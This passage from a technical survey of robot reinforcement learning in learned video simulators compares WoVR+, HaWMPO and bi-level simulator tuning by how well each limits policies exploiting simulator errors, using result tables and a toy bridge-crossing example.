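*WoVR+* (2026) extends the method to several cameras and longer tasks. One task, packing a phone in a box, had four stages and took about 700 control steps. When the video model simulated the whole task, it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. When it started from real images of the beginning of a stage, its estimates stayed closer to the real robot's results. The researchers therefore trained the policy on each stage separately, starting from such images and using a reward specific to that stage, and then tested it on the whole task.

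| Training | Successes in 20 real trials |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 |
| Starts near one critical moment, as in *WoVR* | 10 |
| Stage starts, as often as the policy normally reaches each stage | 4 |
| Stage starts, all stages equally often | 15 |

Shorter episodes can't be the whole explanation, because the method with only 4 successes used them too. That method practised the last stage too rarely and completed it in 4 of 18 attempts, while the method that practised the stages equally completed it in 15 of 16. The improvement from 6 successes to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 10 or 11 could be.

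Across six other real tasks, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 120 recorded attempts per task to train the video model. Success rates in the video model and on the robot correlated at 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. As with *X2Real*, this correlation doesn't rule out exploitation, since the researchers measured it before training any policy in the model.

### Paying less for doubtful successes

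Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model alone and reduce the reward when its predictions look unreliable. They trained a detector on generated clips paired with recordings of what really happened. The detector gives each new clip a score H between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

People labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. The detector ranked a hallucinated clip above a non-hallucinated one about 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by image sharpness alone was worse than guessing, because a false prediction can look clear.

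On three groups of LIBERO tasks, *HaWMPO* raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of *WoVR* without its retraining step reached 60.9%. The results were uneven, with a gain of 8 points on one group and a loss of 2.4 on another. On a humanoid robot, *HaWMPO* succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, *WoVR* in 29 and the original policy in 27. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

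This penalty is milder than MOPO's. In most of the experiments α was 0.3, so even a success that was certainly hallucinated kept 70% of its reward, which was still more than a real failure received. The learning algorithm weakens the penalty further. From each attempt's reward, it subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same task, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one attempt in the group appears to succeed, a reward of 0.7 gives the same result as a reward of 1, so the penalty has no effect even when that success is false.

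### Tuning the simulator for deployed return

All these repairs are meant to make the simulator more accurate or the policy more cautious about the simulator's errors. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes adjusting the simulator until training in it produces a policy that does well in deployment. An inner level trains a policy in the simulator, and an outer level changes the simulator's parameters θ, which can include its rewards, to raise that policy's real return.

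The outer level needs to know how a change in θ would alter the trained policy. Let φ be the policy's parameters and g(φ, θ) the gradient that simulator training follows. When training has converged, g(φ, θ) = 0. If θ changes slightly, φ has to change so that g stays at zero, which gives

dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ (∂g/∂θ)

The designer multiplies this by the effect of φ on the real return, estimated from deployment data, to find which way to adjust the simulator.

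Suppose the traveller trains with the entropy term used in DARC, so that each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its simulated return. When the simulated bridge holds with probability 0.9, the traveller crosses it about half the time and gets a return of 4.61 in deployment. Reducing the holding probability by 0.01 raises the return in deployment by about 0.18, so the outer level reduces it. The outer level continues past the true value of 0.1, because the traveller crosses slightly less often as the simulated bridge gets worse, and the return in deployment is highest when the simulated bridge never holds.

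Without the entropy term, the traveller would always cross while the simulated probability was above 0.85. A small change in that probability would then have no effect on the policy, so the gradient would be zero and the method would get stuck. Anand and colleagues assume that the trained policy changes smoothly with the simulator and that the matrix ∂g/∂φ has an inverse. Computing this inverse can take a lot of computation for a large network.

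They also prove that the policy need not converge before each adjustment to the simulator, as long as the policy changes much faster than the simulator does. They suggest choosing the most accurate simulator when several lead to the same best policy. Their demonstration uses only simple simulated examples, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on a robot.

### Real data and remaining errors

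| Method | Real data it needs | What a policy could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal simulations and domain randomisation | Possibly none for training, but the designer must know what to vary | Anything the designer did not vary |
| *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* | A million steps in its policy tests, many of them chosen to find errors | Errors that the data collector avoided or missed |
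| *WoVR* | 2,500 episodes per group of ten tasks, some from the improved policy | Errors that only later policies encounter |
| *WoVR+* | 100 demonstrations and 120 attempts per task on six real tasks | Errors within a stage |
| *HaWMPO* | Recordings to train the video model and the detector | Errors the detector misses, and isolated false successes |
| Bi-level tuning | New transitions and rewards as the policy changes | Errors that matter for another task or learning algorithm |

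The timing of the data matters as well as the amount. Suppose the simulator contains ten bridges as overrated as the first, and nobody has crossed any of them. Training leads the traveller to one, and real crossings reveal the mistake. If correcting the simulator for that bridge leaves the other nine overrated, the next policy crosses one of those. Retraining once, as *WoVR* does, would leave the traveller on a bad bridge, and correcting all ten would take ten rounds.

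A policy that seeks errors could test all ten bridges before training begins, though each crossing would score 7.5 points less on average than taking the gravel, and on a real robot it might break something. Randomising the strength of every bridge would discourage the traveller from crossing any of the ten without requiring any real crossings, but it would also discourage the traveller from crossing an eleventh bridge that really was safe.
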